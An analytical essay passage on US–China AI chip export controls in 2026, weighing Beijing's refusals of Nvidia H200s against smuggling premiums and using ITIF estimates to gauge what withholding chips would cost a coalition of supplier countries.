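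China's behaviour in 2026 gives conflicting signals about how much it values chips. Beijing held back Nvidia H200s that Washington had approved, and only began letting them in, case by case, in August. Yet by early November, other Chinese buyers were paying smugglers a premium of about $280,000 for each B300.

The two signals are compatible, because a company considers only what it can earn with a chip. A government's calculation is closer to

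value to the state = buyers' gain + wider benefits − harm from dependence.

The harm from dependence includes lost sales for domestic chipmakers and the danger of a later cut-off. The smugglers' prices are evidence that at least some buyers gain a lot from the chips. Beijing's refusals imply that it thought the harm from dependence outweighed both kinds of benefit for the chips it blocked. It could still have valued those chips, and if anything, the refusals suggest that it would give up a lot for independence.

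The implications for a coalition depend on why Beijing refused some chips. A trustworthy promise of supply could overcome the fear of another cut-off, but not a wish to protect Huawei, since China's exclusion gives Huawei a protected market anyway. Beijing may also have refused the chips to convince Washington that its controls gave it little leverage.

The refusals are also weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a complete ban. Until November, Chinese companies could rent newer chips abroad on a large scale, so they lost less by giving up H200s than they would now. The approvals in August show that the government's resistance had limits. If China loosened its import rules further now that the United States has restricted renting, that would be good evidence that Beijing had been relying on rented chips.

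The premium probably overstates what the Chinese government would concede to regain access, because the people who would negotiate a treaty are not the few desperate buyers who pay it. A company willing to pay $280,000 extra for a chip might care even more about avoiding inspections or a ban on its next model.

### What denial costs the coalition

A threat to withhold chips is credible only if the coalition would be willing to carry it out. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants to keep export controls to a minimum, estimates what American companies would lose if they stopped selling semiconductors to China. These figures are for the first year:

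| Share of Chinese revenue lost | Revenue | Research spending | Industry jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 billion | $1 billion | Over 8,000 |
| 25% | $19 billion | $3 billion | About 20,000 |
| 50% | $38 billion | $7 billion | Over 40,000 |
| 100% | $77 billion | $14 billion | Over 80,000 |

The last row covers every kind of semiconductor, including memory and the simple chips in cars and appliances, so it greatly overstates the cost of withholding AI chips. The second row is probably closer, since Nvidia's H20 sales were about $18 billion a year when the United States restricted them.

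Even the second row may be too high while AI chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell many of the chips to someone else. ITIF assumes that research spending and jobs fall in proportion to revenue, but a company that quickly finds other buyers has no reason to cut either. The loss would be larger in a glut, such as the one that followed the American limits on remote access in November 2026.

The cost to other members could cause more trouble than the total cost. ITIF estimates that if the United States alone stopped selling to China, South Korean companies would gain $21 billion of the $77 billion in lost US sales, European ones $15 billion, Taiwanese ones $14 billion and Japanese ones $12 billion. A coalition would ask these countries to forgo that business and, if it covered all semiconductors, to give up their existing sales to China as well. Suppliers outside the United States and China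 sell China at least $46 billion of chips a year, according to ITIF's figures. Each of these countries would profit by selling to China anyway. Trager and colleagues try to solve this problem by making enforcement a condition of membership.

The threat is therefore most credible against small importers, because the coalition would lose little revenue by cutting them off. Cutting off China would cost much more, though the United States has already shown that it will accept the loss of AI chip sales for security. China could also retaliate, which Nordhaus's model rules out. In 2023 it banned the use of products from Micron, an American memory maker, in critical infrastructure, and ITIF reports that Micron now plans to stop supplying server chips to China.

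The coalition's lost sales can also speed up erosion. In ITIF's model, Chinese chipmakers gain about $9 billion in revenue in the first year of a complete American withdrawal, and they can invest some of it in better chips. Makers of simpler chips would benefit sooner than Huawei, which already sells every AI chip it can make.
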